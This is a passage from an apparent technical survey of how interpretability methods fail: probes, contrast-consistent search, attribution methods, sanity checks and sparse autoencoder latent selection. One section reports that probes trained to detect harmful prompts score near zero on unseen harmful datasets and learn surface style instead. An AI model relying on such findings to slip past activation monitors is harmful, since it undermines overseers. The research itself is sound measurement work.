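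Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square of the board as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of squares in every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% for a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes misclassified only 1.7% in the best layer. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represents the board, it does not do so in a simple linear form.

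Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the same network, with the same weights, and changed the labels. They labeled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The best accuracy in any layer was:

| Labels | Probe | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
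|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 79.6% | 75.0% |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | Not tested | 99.6% |

The choice of labels matters because a linear probe can fail to recover a disc's color even when the network encodes enough information to determine it. For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc is "mine" (it belongs to the player about to move) and −1 if it is "yours". Let t be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m and t have the same sign, so the product m × t gives its color. Suppose the network encodes m and t, and a linear probe computes am + bt + c, with a positive result meaning black. The two black cases require a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0, so c > 0. The two white cases require a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0, so c < 0. No choice of a, b and c satisfies all four conditions,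 but a nonlinear probe can compute the product.

The scores fit this explanation. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the color of the rest would score about 76%, close to the 75.0% that Nanda and colleagues measured. The conclusion about color was correct as stated, but it would be wrong to infer that the network had no linear record of the board, because the probe's errors came from the choice of labels.

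Nanda and colleagues also checked that the network uses this information. They added the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations to flip a disc, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the added direction. This is much stronger evidence that the network uses the information than the probe's accuracy alone.

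Researchers could find the mistake in Othello-GPT because it is a small network with a known right answer. Large language models show similar gaps between linear and nonlinear probes. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used probes to predict, from GPT-OSS-20B's activations before it answered, whether it would solve a problem. In one test where the model used a lot of reasoning, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.64 and a nonlinear probe reached 0.76. A researcher with only the linear probe would have underestimated what the activations contain. More complex probes don't always solve this, though. When the task was to predict the model's success rate instead of a yes-or-no outcome, the nonlinear probes deteriorated more than the linear ones.

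Missing labels can also create false positives. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a probe with only the labels "true" and "false" has no label for statements the model knows nothing about, such as a claim about a town absent from its training data. The probe still labels these statements true or false, sometimes with high confidence.

### Searching for knowledge without labels

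Truth probes normally need people to label statements as true or false, which doesn't work for questions that people can't answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels. CCS turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the language model's activations for both, then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the first and the average "No" activation from the second, so that the final word is less easy to identify from the activations.

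A linear probe with a sigmoid then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimizes the average of this loss:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term is zero when at least one of the probabilities is 0.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
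|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second term raises the loss of a probe that answers 0.5 to everything from a perfect 0 to 0.25. The table also shows that a failed run can have a loss below 0.25. The best constant answer, 0.4, gives a loss of 0.20, so the loss can fall from 0.25 to 0.20 while the probe still gives every text the same answer.

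This loss isn't convex, so different starting points can lead to different probes. Burns and colleagues trained each probe ten times from random starts and kept the one with the lowest loss. Without labels, they couldn't compare the probes' accuracy. Choosing by loss removes runs that stopped near a constant answer, but it can't distinguish between two probes that reach the same low loss by tracking different things.

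Averaged over ten datasets and five language models, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When the researchers put absurd wrong answers in front of each question, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. These results made it plausible that CCS had found something closer to knowledge than to the model's output.

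Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a low loss is no evidence of that. Take any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, and let h be 1 for yes and 0 for no. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a loss of

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0 = 0

The probe achieves the best possible loss even though it is unrelated to truth. The proof shows that such probes exist as functions, but a linear probe may be unable to compute a given one, and training may never find it. Experiments are therefore needed to determine what the search finds in practice.

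Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews, then trained CCS from 50 starting points using Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance (50%), and many of the probes instead detected with 100% accuracy which word had been added. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The researchers note that the probes might only have detected whether her answer matched the one at the end of the prompt.

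In a third experiment, the prompt explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the probes then followed Alice's answers on that topic and the rest gave the right ones, although the probes differed only in their starting values. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that CCS finds whichever feature is most prominent in the activations, whether or not it represents knowledge. Probes trained with labels worked well in all their experiments, so the correct answers were available in the activations even when CCS found a different feature.

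Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, explain part of this preference. They trained CCS on Llama-2-7b from 30 starting points per dataset. Accuracy was 99% every time on statements about cities, but 71 ± 14% on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. When they removed the second term of the loss and blocked the constant answer of 0.5 in other ways, accuracy still dropped sharply on the datasets where CCS normally works, in one case from 100% to 59%. The term must therefore do more than prevent that answer. It favors directions along which the activations vary a lot, and in this kind of data those often include both truth and the presence of a conspicuous word like "Banana".

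An alternative to CCS replaces the search with an eigenvalue problem and performs about as well. The problem can be solved exactly and doesn't depend on a starting point, so the results don't vary between runs. The method can still find the wrong feature, but the eigenvalues provide a useful warning because they indicate whether the dataset isolates a single feature that differs between the paired texts.

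### Collapse outside the training data

The same ambiguity affects probes trained with labels. If harmful prompts in the training data also differ from harmless ones in style, a probe can separate the two by style alone, and a test set from the same source won't reveal it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested this on seven language models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts from the last layer's activations, using a collection called Alpaca for the harmless examples and one of two other collections for the harmful ones. They then tested the probes on three collections that the probes had never seen. With ForbiddenQuestions as the harmful training set, the largest model in each family gave these accuracies:

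| Model | Same collections | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27b | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 99.4% | 94.8% | 2.5% | 6.9% |

Each new collection contains only harmful or only harmless prompts. The probes classified almost everything as harmless, so their high scores on Dolly, where every prompt is harmless, are misleading. A badly placed threshold could cause this, but it doesn't fully explain the Gemma probe's results. That probe flagged 10.2% of the harmless Dolly prompts and none of the harmful HarmBench prompts, which is worse than flagging prompts at random. Probes trained with the other harmful set, BeaverTailsEval, did better but still flagged only 10% to 43% of the harmful prompts.

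To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping the structure, so that a request for instructions to make a bomb became one about making bread. Probes that had been nearly perfect on the originals correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the new prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases had 84% to 100% accuracy on the original collections, so high accuracy there did not require the network's understanding of harm.

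These experiments reveal more about the probes than about the language models, which may represent harm in a way that the probes did not learn from their training data. To address this, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained new probes on the altered text. Across more than 2,000 probes, they measured how well true and false statements could be separated after typos, translation or unusual word order. For Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC was at least 0.96 on a set of simple original statements and fell as the wording became less like ordinary text. Because the probes were trained on the altered text, this drop is better evidence that the models' representations had changed. However, heavy typos and machine translation may also have removed some of the information from the text itself.

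A lower score doesn't always mean a worse representation. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each score with a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is the most that the full input could predict. The share of the available room that a probe recovers is

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg trained a network to combine the results of several studies into one estimate, a task for which both the floor and the ceiling of a probe's score are known. The score was R², the share of the variation in the target that the probe predicts. When the data changed, R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data contained less information about the target. The floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09 and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, so the probe recovered 78% of the range between them (0.63/0.81) before the change and 82% (0.31/0.38) after it. For published probes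 on language models, researchers can only estimate these limits, so correcting for them is less certain.

How far a probe's accuracy drops also depends on how the new data differ from its training data. Mishra and colleagues trained probes on four language models to tell correct medical answers from incorrect ones, then varied one thing at a time. AUROC fell by about 0.03 on new medical specialties, 0.10 on new writing styles, and 0.12 and 0.21 on two other exam collections. Some probes hold up well. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions to predict whether a model was about to answer correctly, and the probes also worked on various other sets of factual questions.

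A probe may still rank examples well on new data but classify them poorly at its old threshold. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests kept a similar AUROC when moved from a language model to versions derived from it. But a threshold chosen on one dataset didn't work on another, and on an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

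## When do attribution methods miss what matters?

Saliency can miss an input that determined the output, as in the earlier example of a nearly flat curve. Methods that avoid this problem can fail in other ways, and the scores researchers use to compare attribution methods don't always reveal these failures.

### Saturation

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a function of one input:

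f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then saturates and stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the saliency is also 0.

Integrated gradients avoids this. Between a baseline of 0 and the input of 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the correct answer. In general, its attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the outputs at the input x and the baseline x′. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

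In practice, a computer averages the slope over a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues divide the path into equal steps and take the slope at the end of each. With 4 steps, the points are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. Only the first has a slope of 1, so the result is 2 × 1/4 = 0.5. With 100 steps, 49 points have a slope of 1 and the result is 0.98. The total should be f(2) − f(0) = 1, so a researcher can see from the shortfall that the calculation needs more steps. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend this check and found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network.

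The check covers only the total, so errors in the individual attributions can cancel. For f(x₁) − f(x₂) at the input (2, 2), with the baseline (0, 0) and 4 steps, the two attributions are 0.5 and −0.5 instead of 1 and −1. They still add up to 0, the correct total.

Even an exact calculation can give zero to an input that matters. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at the input (1, 3) with the baseline (0, 0). Along the straight path between them, x₁ is always the smaller number, so integrated gradients gives it the full change of 1 and gives x₂ nothing. But lowering x₂ to 0 would lower the output to 0. Another method, Shapley-Shubik, changes the inputs one at a time and averages over the possible orders, which gives each input 0.5. Both answers satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between them somewhat subjective.

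The baseline can also hide important features. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so with a black baseline every black pixel gets zero attribution, even if the network recognizes an animal by its black stripes. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) say that people commonly misinterpret a zero attribution to mean that a feature is irrelevant. They also argue that attribution methods disagree too much to be measuring the same kind of importance.

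### Empty Grad-CAM maps

Grad-CAM weights each channel by its average gradient, so it can hide a strong local effect. Suppose a channel has four positions. Its activation is 2 at the first and 0 at the others, and the gradients are 3, −1.5, −1.5 and −1. Raising the activation at the first position would strongly raise the class score. But the average gradient is −0.25, so the channel contributes 2 × (−0.25) = −0.5 to the map at that position. If no other channel contributes positively, the final ReLU sets this position to 0 and the whole map is empty.

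*Understanding Character Recognition using Visual Explanations Derived from the Human Visual System* (2021) attributes the missing maps for a few samples to negative weights. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) also found all-zero Grad-CAM maps for some of its data and discarded those cases. Its Grad-CAM results therefore cover only the cases with nonzero maps.

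In the original paper, *Grad-CAM* (2016), removing the ReLU raised the error in locating objects by 15.3%, because negative values tend to mark parts of the image that belong to other classes. A researcher can instead keep the ReLU for the final map and inspect the values before it whenever the map is empty.

The result can also depend on the software. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) points out that some programs use only the positive gradients but are still labeled Grad-CAM. In the example above, such a program would give the channel a weight of 3/4 and the first position a value of 1.5. Two programs labeled Grad-CAM could therefore produce different maps for the same picture, one with a bright spot and the other empty.

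### Poor surrogates and empty masks

LIME returns a list of important features even when its linear surrogate model fits the network badly. Suppose a network scores how negative a review is. It gives 1 point if the text contains exactly one of "not" and "bad", plus 0.1 if it contains "really". For the text "not bad really", removing either "not" or "bad" changes the score by 1, while removing "really" changes it by only 0.1.

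Hiding words in every combination gives eight versions of the text. Across these versions, "not" and "bad" each raise the score as often as they lower it, so their coefficients are 0. "Really" has a coefficient of 0.1 and ranks as the most important word. The surrogate's R² is only 1%, which would alert a researcher who checked it. This calculation weights all eight versions equally, while LIME normally gives more weight to versions close to the original, which would help here.

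However, LIME can fit well and still miss what matters. If it varies the saturated function's input only between 1.5 and 2.5, the output is always 1 and a flat line fits perfectly. Sundararajan and colleagues also point out that nothing guarantees that the region LIME explores extends beyond the flat part.

A typical mask method minimizes

f(picture without the region) + λ · (share of the picture removed)

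The second term is a sparsity penalty. Without it, the mask could remove everything. Suppose a dog covers 20% of a picture, and the network's score for "dog" is 0.9 for the whole picture and 0.1 with the dog removed. With λ = 1, removing the dog gives 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, which is better than the 0.9 for removing nothing. With λ = 5, removing the dog gives 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, which is worse than 0.9, so the search correctly returns an empty mask. Activation maximization likewise returns a flat image when its penalty is too strong.

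The search can also get stuck at an empty mask even when the penalty is reasonable. Suppose the picture contains two dogs, each covering 10% of it, and either one is enough to keep the score at 0.9. With λ = 1, removing one dog adds 0.1 to the penalty and leaves the score unchanged. A search that removes one region at a time therefore stops, although removing both dogs would bring the total down to 0.3. Removing the whole picture is a quick test for both problems. If the score drops sharply but the search returned an empty mask, the penalty or the search is at fault.

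### Missed components in language models

Researchers also use attribution to find the internal components that produce a language model's answer. Activation patching measures each component's effect directly. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) give the language model Pythia-12B a prompt about Barcelona, for which it should predict "Spain", and a matching prompt about Beijing. They replace one component's activation in the Barcelona run with its value from the Beijing run and measure how much less likely "Spain" becomes. Each component needs its own run, and Chinchilla 70B, a larger model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a 1,024-token prompt.

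Attribution patching (AtP) estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward run:

estimated effect = change in activation × gradient

Researchers can then verify the largest estimates with activation patching, which removes false positives. False negatives are more serious, because researchers may never patch a component that has a large effect but a small estimate.

Saturated attention is one reason gradient-based attribution can miss a large effect. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens by scoring one token's "query" against other tokens' "keys" and turning the scores into weights with a softmax. If only one key changes, its weight is σ(s), where s is its score relative to the others and σ is the sigmoid function. At s = 6, the weight is 0.998 and the slope is about 0.0025. If patching lowers s to −6, the weight falls by 0.995, but the fall estimated from the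 gradient is only 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03.

Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP*, recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the example, it would start from the correct fall of 0.995. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward runs.

False negatives also arise when two effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 1.00 on the output and an indirect effect of −0.90 through a later layer, so its true effect is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

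AtP* therefore makes one estimate per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, blocking the second gives 1.00, and blocking the third gives 0.01. AtP* adds up the sizes of these estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one, which gives 1.01/2, or about 0.5. This estimate is five times too high, but a high estimate ensures that someone verifies the component.

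Kramár and colleagues tested Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. AtP found the most important components with less compute than the alternatives they tried, and AtP* improved on it. For attention components in the Barcelona example, most of the improvement came from recomputing the attention weights. The layer-blocking step recovered three neurons whose effects AtP had badly underestimated. Two of them had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as expected if effects cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so it needs another explanation, perhaps two indirect effects that cancelled. The step helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

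AtP* can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues added a way to bound the size of any missed effect. They set aside the components with the highest estimates, for example the top 1,024, and repeatedly patch random subsets of the rest. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. If effects add up, the difference estimates the component's effect. They then use a statistical test to set an upper bound on the remaining components' effects with, for example, 99% confidence.

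This bound depends on the effects being roughly additive. Suppose patching component A changes the output by 1, but only while ten other components keep their original activations. If each component has a 10% chance of being in a patched subset, all ten remain unpatched only 35% of the time, and the procedure estimates A's effect at 0.35. Patching smaller subsets reduces this error.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a patch. They argue that fixes like AtP*, which correct only the nonlinearity next to the component, are therefore incomplete. Their own correction adds ½ × δ² × curvature to the estimate, where δ is the change in a single activation and curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes. In the attention example, this raises the predicted fall from 0.03 to 0.21, still far below the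 true 0.995. But the correction is about six times as large as the original estimate, which is a clear sign that the estimate is unreliable.

Zhang and Wang use this ratio as a reliability score and flag estimates above 0.3. On Pythia-410M, the threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, although 64% of its flags were false alarms. In GPT-2, it flagged an attention head that ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, and the correction moved the head up to 12th. The correction can overshoot, and on one Pythia-410M task it raised the error from 22% to 47%. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps brought it down to 18%. Zhang and Wang left AtP* out of their main comparison, so the comparison doesn't show whether their method or AtP* misses fewer components.

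*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) measures a small sample of components exactly and shifts the other estimates by the sample's median error. On the language model Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time verifying the largest estimates.

However, the sample has to be representative. When they calculated the shift from the components with the largest estimates, the error rose in eight of nine settings, in one case by 93%. In a separate experiment, they learned corrections from earlier prompts, again mostly from components with large estimates. On one task, this raised the error in the average effects by 52%, which they consider consistent with selection bias.

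### Maps that look right for an untrained network

An attribution map can show an object clearly without revealing anything about what the network learned. One common method multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value. Suppose a network with random weights has a gradient of +1 or −1 at every pixel. The size of each product is then the pixel's brightness, so a map of these sizes is a copy of the picture, and a dog in the picture will be visible in the map even though the network was never trained.

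Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backward, and recomputed the map each time. If the map barely changes, it can't depend much on what those layers learned. They also compared maps from networks trained on real and on random labels. Guided Backpropagation, which passes back only positive gradients through active ReLUs, was among the methods that failed. Its maps stayed sharp and similar even with random weights in the upper layers.

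Binder and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to using the randomization test to rank methods. A map of pure noise can pass easily, because randomizing the weights produces different noise. A good map may stay partly the same and score worse, because channels with strong activations in the lower layers tend to keep a strong influence on the output even when the layers above them are random. Hedström and colleagues (2024), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, tried to repair the test. One version averages out noise in the maps. Another randomizes the whole network and measures how much more complex the map becomes, instead of how similar it stays.

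These objections cast more doubt on passing the randomization test than on failing it. A map that stays the same when the whole network is randomized can't explain what the network learned, but a map that changes may still be wrong about the trained network. The same kind of control works for other interpretability methods.

### Scores that don't flag a bad method

Researchers often compare attribution methods by removing the inputs that a method ranks highest and measuring how the output changes. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) tested whether two scores of this kind could detect a strongly biased method. They trained two language models, BERT and ModernBERT, to classify randomly labeled strings of 20 tokens, so no token or position could help predict the label. An unbiased method should then rank each position as the most important about equally often.

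For BERT on strings of punctuation marks, the plain gradient had a position bias of 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.23 to 0.31 for five other methods. All six methods were applied to the same networks, so the networks alone can't account for the difference.

Sufficiency is the drop in the predicted probability of the correct label when only the top-ranked token remains, and lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when that token is removed, and higher is better. For BERT, the plain gradient scored 0.00 on both, and the other methods scored between −0.03 and 0.01, so neither metric clearly distinguished the plain gradient from the other methods. A sufficiency of zero would normally count in its favor.

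The networks had learned nothing useful and performed at chance, so removing tokens could hardly change their predictions, and scores near zero are expected. The result therefore shows that these scores can't detect a biased method when the network has failed to learn the task, but not that they fail on networks that work well.

Scores for evaluating attributions in image networks have a problem even when the network works well, because a program can't remove a pixel without putting something in its place. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, studied two popular scores. Deletion replaces the pixels ranked most important first and measures how quickly the class score falls. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values and restores the pixels in the same order.

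Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 attribution methods on the image classifier ResNet50, using 11 kinds of replacement for deleted pixels, such as zeros, noise and local averages. The methods' ranking on the Deletion metric changed greatly with the replacement. Picard and colleagues also prove that the best method can depend on the replacement even for a linear model.

Suppose a model outputs 2x₁ + 1.5x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are pixel values from −1 (black) to 1 (white), and the input is (0.6, 1). Replacing a pixel with gray (0) lowers the output by 1.2 for the first pixel and 1.5 for the second. Replacing it with black lowers the output by 3.2 for the first and 3.0 for the second. The second pixel therefore matters more when the replacement is gray, but the first matters more when it is black, so a method that ranks them correctly for gray looks wrong when tested with black.

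The Insertion ranking was much more stable because about 80% of the score came from images unlike anything in the training data. This is worrying, since the score then largely measured how the network handles strange images. Most of the Deletion score came from more ordinary images, so it may be more reliable if the replacement removes information.

Picard and colleagues found that the existing ways of replacing part of an image made it less realistic when they removed more information. Filling the gap with realistic content doesn't solve this, because the new content can contain the same evidence. For example, if a network recognizes huskies by the snow behind them, an image generator may replace the snow with more snow.

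Their proposed replacement is an image that produces zero activation in the network's second-to-last layer, which removes information with less distortion than the alternatives. They search for this image with MACO, the feature visualization method described earlier, and acknowledge that the search isn't guaranteed to find the best one. A failed visualization could therefore distort an attribution method's score.

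## Which units do studies leave out?

When a method fails on a unit, researchers can drop the unit, retry until the method produces a result, or score the unit as zero. They can also avoid the failure by never sampling units of that kind. Suppose a study rates the visualizations of 100 units from 0 to 1. The search fails on 20 units, and the other 80 average 0.7. The overall average is 0.70 if the researchers drop the failures and 0.56 if they score them as zero. If a second attempt produces images for all 20 that average 0.4, the overall average is 0.64. Researchers who sampled only from layers where the search works well would also report about 0.70, without knowing that they had left anything out.

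The retention rule is the criterion for keeping a unit in an analysis. Papers rarely use that term, and they often state the rule as a minimum count or a software setting in an appendix.

### Latents that activate too rarely

To explain a latent of a sparse autoencoder, researchers collect inputs that activate it. A dead latent has no such inputs, so they usually drop it. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 latents. Of these, 168 never activated on 100 million examples. Another 292, which the researchers called "ultralow density", activated on fewer than one example in a million and had other unusual properties. The researchers excluded both groups, 460 latents or 11% of the total, from further analysis.

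The share of dead units can be much larger. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On a sample of 10 million tokens, about 2% of the latents were dead in the autoencoder with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million, and 65% in the one with 34 million. Some of those latents may have activated in a larger sample. A latent that activates once per 100 million tokens on average has a 90% chance of appearing dead in a sample of 10 million.

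A latent may be dead because the sparse autoencoder, a separate network from the language model, has more latents than it can use, and not because researchers overlooked part of the language model. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) therefore treats dead latents as a defect of the sparse autoencoder and makes their absence one of five criteria for a good one. Even when a large share of latents are dead, the rest may not cover everything. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) points out that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, yet the largest sparse autoencoder had latents for only about 60% of them.

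Recent figures for image networks are much lower. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, trained one sparse autoencoder on each of six networks. In four of the autoencoders, the share of dead latents rounded to 0.0%, and in the other two it was 1.0% and 2.5%. These autoencoders had only 3,840 or 7,680 latents, however, so dictionaries with millions may still have the problem.

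Many studies also drop latents that do activate, but not often enough to test. O'Neill and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on medical text and had a language model write an explanation of each latent. They then tested whether the explanation predicted which texts activate the latent. They used 40 examples to write each explanation and 50 to test it, but excluded latents with fewer than 250 examples. The paper doesn't explain that threshold or report how many latents fell below it.

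The evaluation used 49 million tokens in passages of 256 tokens, or about 191,000 passages. If each example is a separate passage, a latent had to activate in at least 1 in 766 passages to pass the rule. The paper's argument is that training on medical text leaves room for specific concepts that a general sparse autoencoder would miss. A rare disease is a good example of such a concept, but a latent for one is also the kind that the rule is most likely to remove.

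To limit computation, O'Neill and colleagues also scored at most 1,000 latents per sparse autoencoder. That is 1.5% of the latents in their dictionary of about 65,000. They don't explain how they chose the 1,000. If the choice was random, the cap only makes the average less precise, whereas the minimum of 250 examples systematically excludes latents that rarely activate. Delphi and SAEBench, two software packages for evaluating sparse autoencoders, also set a minimum number of activations.

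Some tests require a minimum number of activating texts by design. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) show a person or a language model five short texts, four that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and ask which is the odd one out. The four activating texts come from the same tenth of the latent's activations, ranked by strength. Testing all ten tenths therefore takes at least 40 activating texts, so a latent with only 20 can't be fully tested, however clear its meaning is.

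Without a minimum activation count, a test can fail silently. Zhang and Wang describe a latent that activates on 0.01% of tokens, some about Socrates and others about Los Angeles. A test on 1,000 random tokens has a 90% chance of including none of them. The explanation "this latent never activates" would then be right on every token tested, like the probe that always predicts the more common label. A minimum count prevents this false success by excluding the latent from the results.

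### Latents that activate too often

Colin and colleagues also excluded latents that activate on more than 10% of image patches (their networks divide each image into 196 or 256). This removed between about 7 and 90 candidates per network. Their stated reason is that they follow a 2025 paper by Sun and colleagues, although that paper's title calls such latents "features, not bugs".

Leaving out 90 frequent latents excludes a lot of a network's activity. The sparse autoencoders allow at most 38 active latents per patch. If each of the 90 is active on more than 10% of patches, together they fill more than 9 of those 38 places on average, or roughly a quarter, though they make up at most about 2% of the dictionary.

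Zhang and Wang found a similar imbalance in language models. In sparse autoencoders with 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten most frequently active latents typically supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and in some cases over 30%. The latents that contributed most were harder to interpret and more redundant than the others. If the same is true of image networks, a cutoff that excludes frequently active latents removes some of the hardest cases and makes the rest look more interpretable.

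### Retrying until the search succeeds

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, describe an unusually explicit rule for retries. They compared nine image networks and needed visualizations for many units in each. The usual settings had been tuned for one network, GoogLeNet, but the best settings varied between networks and sometimes between two units in the same layer. Fixed settings would therefore have put some networks at a disadvantage.

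Their search produces several images at once, with a diversity term that rewards differences between them, so that the images can show more than one of the things a unit responds to. Too much weight on this term lowers the activation. The procedure therefore tries weights of 1, 10, 100 and so on until the images activate the unit less than the photograph that activates it most does. It then takes six steps to narrow down the largest weight that avoids this.

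Suppose the strongest photograph gives an activation of 8. A weight of 1 gives 12, a weight of 10 gives 9, and a weight of 100 gives 5. The procedure then searches between 10 and 100 for the largest weight that still gives at least 8. If none of the six attempts reaches 8, it keeps the images from the weight of 10.

Every image shown to a participant therefore activates the unit at least as strongly as the best photograph. Images from the 2017 method often fell short of this standard in the *VITAL* experiments. Before trying any weights, the procedure also checks that a search without the diversity term beats the best photograph. The description doesn't cover what happens to a unit that fails this check, so readers can't tell whether any units dropped out at this step.

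The rule selects for activation, which doesn't guarantee a readable or representative image, but nobody has to judge the picture. If researchers instead change the settings until an image looks meaningful, they are likely to find one eventually, even for a unit with no clear pattern. Readers can't tell from the published image how many attempts came before it.

### Scoring a failure as a negative result

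*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) keeps every unit and counts how many match a concept. It uses images in which people have outlined objects, parts, textures and other concepts. For each unit, it marks the regions where the activation is in the unit's top 0.5% and compares them with the outlines of each concept. The score is the area where the two overlap divided by the area that either covers, pooled over all the images. A unit counts as a detector if its best score is above 0.04.

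This threshold is lenient. If the channel's regions and the concept each cover 100 pixels and share 8, the score is 8/192, or 0.042, and the channel passes. If they share 7, the score is 7/193, or 0.036, and the channel does not count as a detector. It is still included in the total, so the share of detectors is a share of all channels. But a channel that responds to something nobody outlined gets the same result as one with no pattern. Colin and colleagues object that the approach is limited by its vocabulary of concepts and wrongly equates matching a concept with being interpretable.

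Na, Choe and colleagues (2019) had the same problem with networks that classify or translate text in *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*. For each unit, they took the ten training sentences that activated it most and split them into phrases, words and parts of words. They then repeated each piece until it was as long as an average sentence, fed it to the network, and assigned the unit the three pieces that activated it most.

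This procedure returns three concepts for any unit, even one that responds to none of them, so the researchers added a check. If repeating a single concept activates a unit less than its top sentences do, they don't count the unit as sensitive to that concept. They call a unit non-interpretable if it isn't sensitive to any. More than 90% of the units passed in every layer and on every dataset, which means up to about 100 units failed in a layer of 1,024.

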